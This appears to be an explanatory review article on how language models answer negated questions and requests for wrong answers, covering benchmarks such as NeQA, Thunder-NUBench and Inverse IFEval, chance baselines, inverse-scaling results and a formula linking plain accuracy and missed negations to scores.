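# How language models handle questions that ask what is wrong

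## What it means to ask a model for the wrong item

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Most of the models people use are also instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests, so that they respond to a question with an answer and not, say, another question. Researchers mostly test these models by asking what is right or true. Less often, they ask what is wrong, and the models' answers are often worse than their knowledge would suggest.

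Suppose a model is asked "Which city is the capital of Spain?" and given two options, Madrid and Barcelona. Changing the question to "Which city is not the capital of Spain?" changes the answer from Madrid to Barcelona. Anyone who knows that Madrid is Spain's only capital can answer both questions. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) built the experiments in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* on this entailment. If one of two options is correct, the other must be incorrect, so the two answers should never clash. With two options, they clash only if a model picks the same one for both questions.

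A plain question asks what is right or true, while a negated question asks what is wrong or not the case. The two differ in polarity. "Which answer is incorrect?" and "Which statement is false?" are negated questions even though neither contains the word "not". Negated questions also have practical uses. Balepur and colleagues mention doctors who reach a diagnosis by ruling out the alternatives, and technicians who find a fault the same way. Developers also use models to grade other models' output, or to discard faulty items from a model's own, and both tasks can amount to asking whether something is wrong.

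### Verdicts, choices and open questions

Some prompts give the model a question with a proposed answer and ask it to judge whether that answer is wrong. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the wording "Is the proposed answer incorrect? Answer Yes or No." If the proposed answer is correct, the model should reply "No" to this question but "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct, even though the judgment is the same.

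Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) point out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that English speakers can answer "Yes" to both "Is Beijing the capital of China?" and "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?", because people often take "isn't" as an invitation to agree. They instead attached the negation to the city and asked whether "{not Beijing}" is the capital, which is clumsy but harder to misread.

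Other requests require the model to choose from a list. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) contains templates that tell the model to "choose the incorrect answer" from options lettered A to D. The word "the" is misleading, since an ordinary four-option question has three incorrect answers. Kim and colleagues give an example from a passage about the guitarist Jimi Hendrix. The plain question is who set fire to his guitar at a 1967 festival, and the options are Hendrix and three other people named in the passage. If the question is instead who did *not* set fire to his guitar, any of those three is a correct answer.

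An open question offers no options to choose from. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model may reply "Madrid". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) still found this kind of mistake in GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Answers to open questions are hard to score. *What BERT is not* (2019), a study of an early language model, used the sentence "A robin is not a…", which has so many true endings that accuracy is not a useful measure. Testers therefore check for the one answer that must not appear. *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (2022) states the rule that a model must not give the original answer once the query is negative, and applies it only to relations where the same answer cannot be correct for both the positive and negative queries.

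That restriction matters because "Madrid" cannot answer both questions about Spain, but "French" is a fair reply both to "Name a language that some Swiss people speak" and to "Name a language that some Swiss people do not speak". The rule is also lenient, since it would accept "banana" as something that is not the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues therefore also check that a changed answer is still of the right kind, in this case a city.

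### What the negation applies to

According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), understanding a negated sentence takes at least two steps, which are recognizing the negating word and grasping its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. The most useful source on scope is *Thunder-NUBench*, a benchmark by So, Lee and colleagues (2025). Each of its 1,261 test items gives a sentence and four rewrites, and the model has to pick the rewrite that negates the whole sentence.

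The negation of "The man who owns the car is my neighbor" is "The man who owns the car is not my neighbor", which is true exactly when the original is false. In "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor", the negation is local. It changes which man the sentence is about but leaves the main claim positive.

Contradiction differs from negation because two contradictory statements can both be false. "She was born in France" and "She was born in Italy" cannot both be true, but both are false if she was born in Peru. The wrong options in a multiple-choice question usually contradict the right one in this way. Knowing the right answer therefore identifies every wrong one, but ruling out one wrong option of four still leaves three possible answers.

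Sentences with "and" are a common source of error. The negation of "He passed the test and received an award" is that he did not pass *or* did not receive an award. Denying only one half is called local negation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, wrongly answered with the local negation for 53% of such compound sentences when its prompt contained only a short definition of negation.

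Some single words can also express negation without "not". The pairs that So and colleagues accept as negations have no middle ground, such as true and false or alive and dead, so denying one asserts the other. They reject happy and unhappy because a person may be neither. "Correct" and "incorrect" behave like true and false when the answer is a single fact, such as the name of a capital, but they fit less well for a long essay with one error. Even when the logic is identical, the wording may affect how well a model understands a negation. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) concludes that models understand negation better when an affix, such as the "in-" of "incorrect", expresses it.

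In tests of whether models can tell these things apart, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, each chose the right rewrite about 88% of the time with the short definition in the prompt. With step-by-step instructions, they reached 94% and 92%. Eleven fluent English speakers, given the same step-by-step instructions on a sample of 50 items, averaged 78%, with individual scores from 58% to 96%. Instruction tuning helped most model families. It raised Llama-3.2-3B from 36% to 51%, for example, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 59%, against 69% for its untuned version.

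So the stronger models of 2025 already had a decent grasp of sentence negation, and their trouble with negated questions is unlikely to come from lacking the concept. But the benchmark is a favorable setting because its prompts name negation as the task and explain how to do it, whereas in a negated question the "not" is one short word among many.

### What a guesser scores

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate random guessing would be, and that baseline is easy to get wrong for negated questions. If *k* of a question's *n* options are right, a random pick answers the plain question correctly with probability *k/n* and the negated one with probability (*n* − *k*)/*n*.

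| Options | Guesser on the plain question | Guesser on the negated question | An 80% score on the negated question, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, one of them right | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Four, one of them right | 25% | 75% | 20% |
| Four, one of them wrong | 75% | 25% | 73% |

The last column rescales each score with the formula (score − chance) / (1 − chance), so that guessing gets zero and a perfect score gets 100%. A raw score of 80% is a fair result with two options, but it is only slightly better than guessing with four options of which three are wrong, because a guesser would pick a wrong one 75% of the time. The bottom row is the exam question "Which of these four statements is false?", where only one option is false and a guesser would pick it 25% of the time.

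Comparing scores on plain and negated questions without correcting for guessing can produce a false finding. Suppose a model understands "not" perfectly, knows 60% of the facts in a test and guesses at the rest. If each question has four options and one right answer, the model scores 70% on the plain questions (60 plus a quarter of 40) and 90% on the negated ones (60 plus three quarters of 40). It would seem better at finding wrong answers than right ones, though it uses the same knowledge for both.

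Cutting the list to two options removes the problem. Balepur and colleagues did this by randomly deleting all but one of the wrong options from each question. The questions in *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) also offer two choices. One asks what a certain Miami Beach hotel is not, and the choices are "hotel" and "download".

On yes-or-no verdicts, random guessing scores 50% on average, but a model that always gives the same answer can score much higher if that answer is correct more often than the other. For example, if nine of ten proposed answers are right, answering "No" every time to "Is this incorrect?" scores 90%.

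### Why the two forms belong together

Suppose a model is asked which city, Madrid or Barcelona, is not the capital of Spain, and it answers "Madrid". It may have ignored the "not", or it may have handled the negation correctly but mistaken Barcelona for the capital. The answer to the negated question alone doesn't show which error it made.

A negated question can also reward a double mistake. A model that takes Barcelona for the capital of Spain and ignores the "not" will answer "Barcelona", and the tester will mark it right. If a model always gives the same answer to the negated question as to the plain one, its score on the negated questions is 100% minus its score on the plain ones. A low score can therefore be a sign of knowledge. If each plain question has four options and one right answer, a model of this sort that knew every fact would score zero on the negated questions, while one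 that knew nothing and guessed would score 75%.

A paired test asks the same model the plain and negated forms of a question and compares the answers. Kim and colleagues argue for this test because a model that fails both forms probably lacks the knowledge, so the error can't be attributed to the negation. They use the term "negation blindness" only when the model answers the plain question correctly and then repeats that answer to the negated one. Their score is the share of all questions on which this happens.

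A model can still look negation-blind by chance on a pair of questions. If it picks at random between two cities, it will answer "Madrid" to both questions a quarter of the time. With four options, this falls to one in sixteen. A fair test therefore needs many pairs.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the model understood the negation either. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports tests in which most models kept giving the original answer to between 48% and 94% of negated questions. One model, trained on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, did so less than 3% of the time. But in SQuAD, 85% of the questions with "n't" and 89% of those with "never" had no answer in the text, so the model could do well by treating those words as a sign that a question was unanswerable, without understanding them. These models are outdated, but a newer model could pass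 a paired test by a similar shortcut.

### Not knowing, not reading, and preferring a word

A model can get a negated question wrong because it lacks the fact or because it misses the negation. When it has to give a verdict, the cause can also be answer bias, a preference for one answer word whatever the question. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested a small model that answered "Yes" nearly every time and still scored 54.8%. A tester has to propose wrong answers as well as right ones to distinguish answer bias from a missed negation.

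| Question about the capital of Spain | Correct verdict | Model that knows the fact but ignores negation | Model that always says Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "Madrid" correct? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is "Madrid" incorrect? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is "Barcelona" correct? | No | No | Yes |
| Is "Barcelona" incorrect? | Yes | No | Yes |

The two faulty models give the same answers to the Madrid questions and differ only on the Barcelona questions. This is a weakness in the yes/no part of Kim and colleagues' test, which builds its questions from the true answer and counts "Yes" to both forms as negation blindness. The test would therefore count a model with a strong bias toward "Yes" as negation-blind. A model that does not know the capital would show neither pattern reliably.

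"Not reading the negation" is an imprecise description, because a "not" can affect a model without changing its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download) on pairs of unfinished sentences that differed only in a negation, and compared how strongly each model favored two possible endings. The models preferred the right ending in 92% to 97% of the plain sentences but in only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is close to chance. They were not guessing, however, because the negation moved their preference toward the right ending in more than 95% of the pairs, even though the wrong ending still came out ahead in roughly half of all pairs.

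Jang and colleagues found a related gap when models judged whether proposed answers were wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones, the models' replies to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" scored 0.665. A measure computed from the models' internal activity on the same questions scored 0.802. Missing information can explain only part of the wrong verdicts, because the models' internal activity already contained much of the information needed for better ones.

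## Why larger models once did worse on negated questions

In the early 2020s, researchers expected larger language models to do better on almost any test. Size here means either the number of parameters, which are the values set by training, or the amount of computation used in training. Negated questions were one of the exceptions. In several tests from 2022 and 2023, large models scored lower than small ones, and often lower than a coin flip would. Tests of newer models in 2025 found the opposite trend, with negation blindness falling as size increased. The reasons for the earlier trend still matter because the same arithmetic applies to any model that sometimes misses a negation.

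### The falling scores

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave the early model BERT fill-in-the-blank sentences. BERT's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can…" and "Birds cannot…", and it completed "A beagle is not a type of…" with "dog". They concluded that such models mostly pick words that often appear alongside the subject, and ignore the negation.

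Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, took nine existing datasets and reversed the instruction in each, so that "Generate the correct answer" became "Generate the incorrect answer". They ran 300 items from each dataset under both instructions, on models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Larger models did better on the original instructions and worse on the negated ones, and the average of the two scores stayed near 50% on every dataset.

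A model that gives the same answer to a question and its negated version would produce this pattern. Random guessing would also average 50% across the two versions, but it would not explain why the two scores moved further apart as models grew.

Instruction-tuned models showed the same decline with size. Jang, Ye and Seo also trained small models on the negated instructions, which raised their scores on those instructions but lowered their scores on the plain ones by about as much. They gave a sample of the items to three 13-year-olds, who averaged 31.3 percentage points above the best method tried on the models.

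The best-known case comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 entries won a prize. One winner was NeQA, by Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang, who inserted "not" after "is" in existing multiple-choice questions. The contest version has 300 questions with two options each, such as whether a beagle is not a type of "dog" or not a type of "pigeon". Crowd workers agreed with the answer key on 98% of a sample.

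Small models scored close to 50% on NeQA. Many model families fell below that once training used more than about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a thirtieth of what the largest GPT-3 took. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this drop to a "distractor task", an easier task that resembles the real one. The smallest models can't handle the question format, so they guess. Larger models can answer the easier question of what a beagle is, so they confidently choose "dog" even when the question asks what a beagle is not.

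If that account is right, accuracy should recover once models are large enough to process the "not" correctly. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this on Google's PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. They also tested prompts containing one solved example, with and without a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer).

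| PaLM's parameters | NeQA score, no example | One example | One example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 43.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| 8 billion | 46.3% | 54.7% | 52.7% |
| 62 billion | 29.0% | 32.7% | 69.3% |
| 540 billion | 40.0% | 61.7% | 89.0% |

Without an example, performance recovered only weakly. The largest model beat the 62-billion-parameter model by 11 points but still scored below chance. Reasoning helped much more than the extra size did, and it eliminated the decline.

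The same thing happened on at least some questions that were originally written with a negation. *MMLU*, a widely used set of exam questions, includes one about where heat "doesn't flow from" under the second law of thermodynamics. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that small models, on average, gave the most confidence to the option that would be right without "doesn't" and the least to the correct one.

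### What instruction tuning changed

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, found that instruction tuning eased the problem, but only for some kinds of task. One of their eight benchmarks has 3,360 unfinished statements, each with a list of words that would complete it wrongly. For example, one statement needs a word for something ibuprofen isn't, so "painkiller" is on its list. The score is the share of a model's five most likely words that are on the list, weighted by probability, so lower is better. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.083, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further tuning, did slightly worse than GPT-3, at 0.195.

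Instruction tuning helped a great deal on tests in which the model reads two sentences, at least one of them with an added "not", and decides whether the first implies the second. GPT-3 got 27% right on one such set and 53% on another, while InstructGPT got 64% and 77%. Telling the model in the prompt that the question required reasoning about negation added another three or four points. FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3, also beat GPT-3 on both sets.

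The one clear exception was a benchmark of sentence pairs like "The man does not own a dog" and "The man does not own a mammal", on which InstructGPT scored 47% against GPT-3's 54%. The first sentence does not imply the second, since the man might own a cat. Truong and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT had learned that dogs are animals and applied the rule in the wrong direction when a sentence contained "not".

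The GPT-3 in these comparisons was text-davinci-001, which *Beyond Positive Scaling* lists as already tuned on demonstrations written by people. The gains therefore show what a later round of tuning added to an earlier one. OpenAI has not published the later version's tuning data, which may also have included questions similar to those in the test.

### Answering the question and noticing the "not"

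Zhou and Zhang later built a larger NeQA with five colleagues at Stanford and studied it in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. The team made 500 of the new set's 1,718 questions by rewriting plain questions with six kinds of negation. Some rewrites negate an action verb ("does not cause"), a linking verb ("is not") or a modal verb ("cannot"). Others negate a conjunction ("not because") or add a negative prefix ("unable"). The last kind leaves the question unchanged and adds an instruction to "choose the wrong answer".

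Negations using prefixes and modal verbs were the only two kinds that showed no clear decline in performance with size. The team guesses that this is because they replace a word, whereas most other negations add a separate "not" that a model can skip. The team does not list the instruction to choose the wrong answer as an exception, so stating the task openly does not seem to have prevented the decline.

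Some of the questions have odd answer choices. One asks what birds cannot do and offers "fly" and "ulster". "Ulster" is a bad ending for any sentence about birds, so a bias toward fluent text could lower a model's score even if the model took the negation into account. The team tested this by varying how plausible the alternative was, and the trend barely changed.

The main experiment tested 17 models from four families on 100 of the questions. These came from the questions that larger models answered clearly better than smaller ones when the negation was removed. This selection makes the decline look steeper than it would across the whole set. Given only the question and its options, the four sizes of GPT-3, from smallest to largest, scored 54%, 54%, 36% and 33%.

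With a hint that a negation means choosing the wrong answer to the original question, scores fell and then rose as model size increased, at 55%, 47%, 35% and 51%. The team also tried worked examples that first answer the plain question and then take the other option, and scores rose with size from 48% to 65%. These examples give the full procedure, so the rise is weaker evidence about whether a model would understand a negation unaided.

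Examples that left out the reasoning could lower scores. Text-davinci-001 scored 31% with no examples and 9% with them, even though each example showed a negated question with its correct answer. The team attributes this to models learning the format of an answer from such examples more than the rule connecting question and answer.

To explain the different curves, the researchers split the task into two skills, answering the underlying question and treating the negated version differently from the plain one. They measured the first with the plain questions. For the second, they showed the model a sentence and its negation, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", and asked whether the two were the same or different. As model size increased, accuracy on the plain questions rose fairly steadily, while accuracy at telling the sentences apart stayed near chance and then jumped.

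### The arithmetic of a missed negation

A short calculation shows the combined effect for questions with two options, one of them right. Let *p* be the model's accuracy on the plain questions and *r* its reversal rate, the share of negated questions it answers as if they were plain.

On a share 1 − *r* of the negated questions, the model takes the negation into account. It rejects the option it believes to be right, and it is correct whenever that belief is correct, which happens with probability *p*. On the remaining share *r*, it repeats its plain answer. That is the correct reply to the negated question only when the plain answer was wrong, with probability 1 − *p*. Adding the two cases gives:

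negated accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

Suppose a model knows a lot (*p* = 0.9) but misses most negations (*r* = 0.8). Out of 100 negated questions, it reads 20 correctly and gets 18 of those right. It answers the other 80 as if the negation weren't there and gets only 8 right, because a mistaken belief cancels out the misreading, for a total score of 26%. A less knowledgeable model (*p* = 0.6) that misses negations at the same rate gets 12 of the 20 and 32 of the 80 right, for a score of 44%.

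The formula is equivalent to *r* + *p*(1 − 2*r*), so each extra point of plain accuracy changes the negated score by 1 − 2*r* points. If *r* is above one half, this change is negative, because the model misapplies its knowledge more often than it uses it correctly. At *r* = 0.8, each point gained on the plain questions lowers the negated score by 0.6 points.

The formula can produce all the curves researchers saw. In the table below, plain accuracy rises from 60% to 75% to 90% as a hypothetical model grows, and only the reversal rate differs between rows.

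| Reversal rate as the model grows | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every size | 50% | 50% | 50% | Flat |
| 0.8 at every size | 44% | 35% | 26% | Falling |
| 0.8, then 0.8, then 0.1 | 44% | 35% | 82% | U-shaped |
| 0.2 at every size | 56% | 65% | 74% | Rising |

Solving the formula for the reversal rate gives *r* = (*p* − negated accuracy) / (2*p* − 1). We can use this with the Stanford team's published scores for four versions of the largest GPT-3 to estimate how often each one missed the negation.

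| Version | Plain questions | Negated questions | Implied reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3 | 76% | 33% | 0.83 |
| text-davinci-001 | 88% | 31% | 0.75 |
| text-davinci-002 | 94% | 56% | 0.43 |
| text-davinci-003 | 95% | 71% | 0.27 |

These estimates are rough because they rest on only 100 questions, but the first two rows illustrate the trap. Text-davinci-001 probably missed no more negations than the original model, yet it scored slightly lower because it had more knowledge. Scores recovered in later versions once *r* dropped below one half. Those versions had new rounds of training but no increase in size that OpenAI has disclosed, so a "scaling curve" through these models mixes the effects of training and size.

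The formula assumes that a model misses negations equally often whether or not it has learned the answer. If it misses them more often when it is most confident in the answer, its score will be even lower than the formula predicts.

A bigger problem is how the team measured the second skill. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 told the plain and negated sentences apart 95% and 99% of the time. If that were the same ability as using the negation, the formula would put their scores on negated questions at about 85% and 93%. They actually scored 56% and 71%. The team says its analysis explains the shape of the trends, not exact scores, but the gap is large. It suggests that a model can notice that a "not" changes the meaning and still give the answer that ignores it.

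### Whether training is to blame

The calculation explains why scores fell, but not why the reversal rate was so high. The usual explanation is the training data, in which people mostly write about what is the case and ask for right answers. Jang, Ye and Seo conjectured that a large model might treat a rare "not" as a grammatical slip and continue with the familiar positive sentence, but they did not test the idea.

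*Beyond Positive Scaling* includes a small test of how the frequency of negation in training data affects this pattern. The team added a sentence to each of a set of film reviews, usually of the form "This does suggest it is good" and occasionally "This does not suggest it is bad". They then trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on these reviews. When 0.01% of the added sentences contained a negation, larger models did worse on negated prompts. At 0.1%, performance fell and then rose as model size increased, and at 1%, larger models did better. Training on the same data three times instead of once had a similar effect to adding more negations. Training rewards a model for its average performance, so it may learn the common sentences first and the rare ones later.

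But the rarity of "not" can't be the whole explanation, because the training task evidently mattered too. Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT from scratch on an invented language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It recalled about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only 20% right on new ones, both positive and negative. After they tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it got every new sentence right.

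García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, ran a more direct test with 381,300 true and false statements, such as "Bills are never part of birds". They tuned Vicuna-13B, an open model of the time, on the positive statements alone. It then labelled 95.7% of new positive statements correctly but only about 6% of negated ones. Putting those figures into the formula gives a reversal rate of about 0.98. When tuned on the negated statements alone, the model labelled only 4.5% of the positive ones correctly. When tuned on both, it labelled about 96% of each kind correctly.

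Training on one polarity can cause an almost total reversal, and training on both can remove it, but this fix did not generalize well. A model trained on positive statements and negations of the whole clause scored 96% on more sentences of those kinds, but 35% when the negation was in a phrase such as "in no context". The model seems to have learned which sentence patterns go with which label more than what negation means.

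### Requests for deliberately wrong answers

Instruction tuning may also give a model the habit of answering correctly, because the people who write its examples nearly always supply the best answer they can. The model therefore gets little practice at giving a wrong answer on request. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of requests that go against such habits. Its 1,012 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, fall into eight types. One type asks for code without comments, and another asks for text with a set number of typing errors.

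Of the prompts, 186 are requests for deliberately incorrect answers. A typical one lists ten easy questions, such as what the largest planet in the solar system is and what a baby dog is called, with instructions to answer all of them but get only five right. Other language models grade the replies, and their grades matched human experts' grades 98% of the time.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Deliberately wrong answers, English | Deliberately wrong answers, Chinese | All eight types, English |
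|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Yes | 90% | 97% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 86% | 97% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 75% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking version | Yes | 58% | 95% | 54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 33% | 14% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 31% | 27% | 50% |
| Kimi K2 | No | 25% | 26% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, instruct version | No | 22% | 20% | 40% |

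All of these models date from 2025 and have successors, so their scores don't indicate current performance, but comparisons between them are more useful. The two versions of Qwen3-235B are the same size, and the one that reasons before answering did far better. Size mattered much less, since the 30-billion-parameter thinking version scored 57% in English, almost as high as the larger thinking version. Reasoning was not always enough, because GPT-OSS-120B also reasons but did poorly on this request, even though it did well on most of the other unusual ones.

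Models can fail in this way even when they can answer the underlying questions. When told to get only one of five questions right, Doubao 1.6, a reasoning model from ByteDance, got all five right. It named the Sun, Tokyo, Russia and the date of Bastille Day, and multiplied nine by three.

### Telling habit from lack of skill

A model that gives the correct answer when asked for a wrong one might be following a habit, or it might be unable to do what was asked. Small changes to the prompt or the sampling should bring out the requested behavior if the problem is habit, but not if the model lacks the ability.

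Some of the *Inverse IFEval* results suggest that models fail out of habit rather than because they lack the skill. When the testers sampled 32 replies to each prompt and kept the best, four of five models scored near or above 90% on the whole benchmark. This is at most suggestive, because a best-of-32 score rewards luck as well as ability. The difference between languages doesn't have that problem. On the same kind of request, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 95% in Chinese and 58% in English, which is hard to explain by a missing skill.

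Other results fit the habit explanation less well. BERT and the original GPT-3 missed negations without any instruction tuning, so it cannot have caused their errors. In the verdict tests of Truong and colleagues, more instruction tuning helped. Models also don't resist all unusual requests equally. The instruct version of Qwen3-235B scored 85% on writing code without comments and 22% on giving deliberately wrong answers. If habit is the cause, the habit of being correct must be much stronger than the habit of commenting code.

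A cleaner test would compare two requests that call for the same reply. "Which of these cities is not the capital of Spain?" has a true answer, Barcelona, which training for truthfulness would not discourage. "Give a wrong answer: which of these cities is the capital of Spain?" also calls for "Barcelona", but as a false answer. A model that fails only on the second request probably either defaults to correct answers or avoids stating falsehoods. A model that fails on both is more likely to be mishandling negation in general.

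Tuning is another way to test whether a model already had the skill to handle negated requests. If a few examples of one kind improve its answers to every other kind, it probably did. García-Ferrero and colleagues found poor transfer between kinds, which suggests the skill was missing, at least in a model from 2023.

It also helps to look at how a model fails, not just how often. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) sorts replies to the instruction to "give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions" into refusals, wrong answers that hint at the truth, correct answers, and wrong answers stated as if they were true. A refusal or a hint shows that the model understood the request. A correct answer is ambiguous, because the model may have missed the instruction or understood it and fallen back on habit. The model's written reasoning or measurements of its internal activity may help to tell which.

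## Multiple-choice questions that ask for the wrong answer

Students who can't spot the right answer to a multiple-choice question often cross out the options they know are wrong and choose from the rest. A language model can use this method, called process of elimination, only if it can identify a wrong option when asked. Balepur and colleagues tested this skill in 2023 on questions with two options. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they used, but the study is still useful because it shows how models fail at this task.

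### Choosing the wrong one of two options

The researchers drew 500 questions at random from each of four datasets. CommonsenseQA and Social IQa test everyday knowledge about things and people, while ARC and OpenBookQA test school science. Each model answered every question twice, once when asked for the correct option and once when asked for the incorrect one. The prompt stated the goal and then gave ten worked examples, five with A as the answer and five with B. A model that missed the word "incorrect" in the instruction could therefore still infer the task from the examples.

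In half of the runs, the worked examples also included a chain of thought. For the negated task, this reasoning covered only why the wrong option was wrong. One example asks what to follow to find the way out of a deep cave, with the options "light" and "mountain". "Mountain" is wrong, according to the reasoning, because nobody can see a mountain from inside a cave. The researchers wanted to stop models from finding the right answer and naming the other one.

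GPT-3.5 was the only instruction-tuned model. The others were untuned versions of two open model families, LLaMA-2 and Falcon. The table shows each model's average scores over the four datasets. Random guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Model | Choosing the right option | Choosing the wrong option | Right option, with reasoning | Wrong option, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 78% | 41% | 81% | 52% |
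| LLaMA-2 13B | 82% | 30% | 84% | 53% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 92% | 77% | 91% | 83% |
| Falcon 7B | 53% | 48% | 63% | 46% |
| Falcon 40B | 85% | 72% | 84% | 60% |
| Falcon 180B | 91% | 87% | 90% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 88% | 80% | 92% | 83% |

Models were worse at choosing the wrong option than the right one in all 56 comparisons (seven models on four datasets, with and without reasoning). Six of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Three of those came from Falcon 7B, which was close to guessing on the plain questions too.

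The gap was much smaller for the largest models. But in the LLaMA-2 family, the 13-billion-parameter model was worse than the 7-billion one at finding wrong options on all four datasets when it did not reason first. The 70-billion model did far better than both. The scaling studies found the same U-shaped curve, and here it appeared even when the models were given ten worked examples.

Instruction tuning can't explain the failures of LLaMA-2 and Falcon, just as it can't explain those of BERT and the original GPT-3. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the training text contains too few explanations of why an answer is wrong.

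Reasoning improved LLaMA-2's choice of wrong options in 10 of 12 cases and GPT-3.5's in two of four, but it never helped Falcon. These results seem surprising given the large gains that reasoning brought the bigger versions of Google's PaLM. The ban on discussing the right option may partly explain the difference. Most people asked for the wrong one of two options would probably work out which is right and then name the other, and *Beyond Positive Scaling* found that examples of this procedure helped larger models. The models in the table might therefore have scored higher with reasoning if their examples had allowed this easier method.

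### Two answers that don't fit together

Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model contradicts itself, so the researchers also counted how often its two answers were consistent. On ARC without reasoning, LLaMA-2 13B's answers were consistent on only 21.7% of questions. On the other 78%, it named the same option as both correct and incorrect.

GPT-3.5 was far more consistent, with answers that agreed on 81.3% of the CommonsenseQA questions when it did not reason first. Some disagreement was inevitable because the models' answers involved a little randomness, so the researchers also asked each question twice in the same form. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer both times 97.3% of the time when asked for the right option and 89.2% of the time when asked for the wrong one.

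On at least some questions, GPT-3.5's usual answers to the two forms contradicted each other. If its usual answers had always agreed, random variation could have produced clashes on at most 13.5% of questions, 2.7% from one form plus 10.8% from the other. The actual rate was 18.7%.

### Arguing for the wrong side

To find out why reasoning failed, Balepur and colleagues read 50 faulty chains of thought from the largest model in each family. Most of the faults were of two kinds. One was the reasoning error, in which the model argued against an option, as the task required, but got the argument wrong. For example, one question asks whether sand or grass will retain more energy from the Sun. The model rejected sand, the right answer, saying that it conducts heat poorly.

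In the other kind, the model argued for an option and then labelled it incorrect. This often happened when the question contained a negation. For example, one question asks which biomolecule, nucleic acid or carbohydrate, does *not* have a carbon-nitrogen bond. The model correctly explained that carbohydrates contain no nitrogen, which makes "carbohydrate" the right answer, but then concluded, "So the incorrect answer is 'carbohydrate'."

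The model had the relevant fact but had to keep track of two negations, one in the question and one in the task. If the question asks which molecule lacks a bond, the incorrect answer is the molecule that has it. The researchers also read 20 faulty chains of thought from the plain task and found mostly reasoning errors, so losing track of which side to argue was more typical of the negated task.

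Some questions don't suit elimination. Balepur and colleagues give the example of 2 + 2 × 2, with the options 4 and 6. It is hard to show that 4 is wrong without first working out that the answer is 6. They avoided mathematics datasets for this reason, but the datasets they used still contained a few such questions, including one about a runner's average speed.

This limits how well we can fairly expect models to do on a test of elimination. A person can reject coal as a renewable resource without knowing the other option, because it is enough to know that coal takes millions of years to form. To pick the wrong answer to a sum, a model has to work out the right answer and then choose the other option, so even a model that understood negation perfectly would have one more step in which to make a mistake.

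### Eliminating options one by one

The full exam technique involves eliminating several options in a row. Balepur and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-2 on the original CommonsenseQA questions, which have five options. At each step, the model named one option as incorrect and the researchers removed it. They then asked the model to choose the correct answer from the remaining options. The model did not see its earlier decisions.

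The table gives the results without reasoning. The second and third columns show how often the right answer was still on the list.

| Options removed | Right answer still listed, LLaMA-2 13B | Right answer still listed, LLaMA-2 70B | Right answer still listed, random removal | Final accuracy, LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| One | 46% | 94% | 80% | 78% |
| Two | 23% | 90% | 60% | 78% |
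| Three | 13% | 79% | 40% | 71% |
| Four | 6% | 64% | 20% | 64% |

(The researchers describe the "still listed" figures as accuracies for a single step, but these match their overall scores only as running totals.)

LLaMA-2 70B was much better than random at removing wrong options, yet every removal left its final score lower than when it chose directly, or at best unchanged from the previous step. A right answer removed by mistake can't be recovered, so even a model that removed a wrong option 90% of the time would keep the right answer through four removals only 66% of the time. LLaMA-2 13B did worse than random because it kept removing the option it would have chosen as correct.

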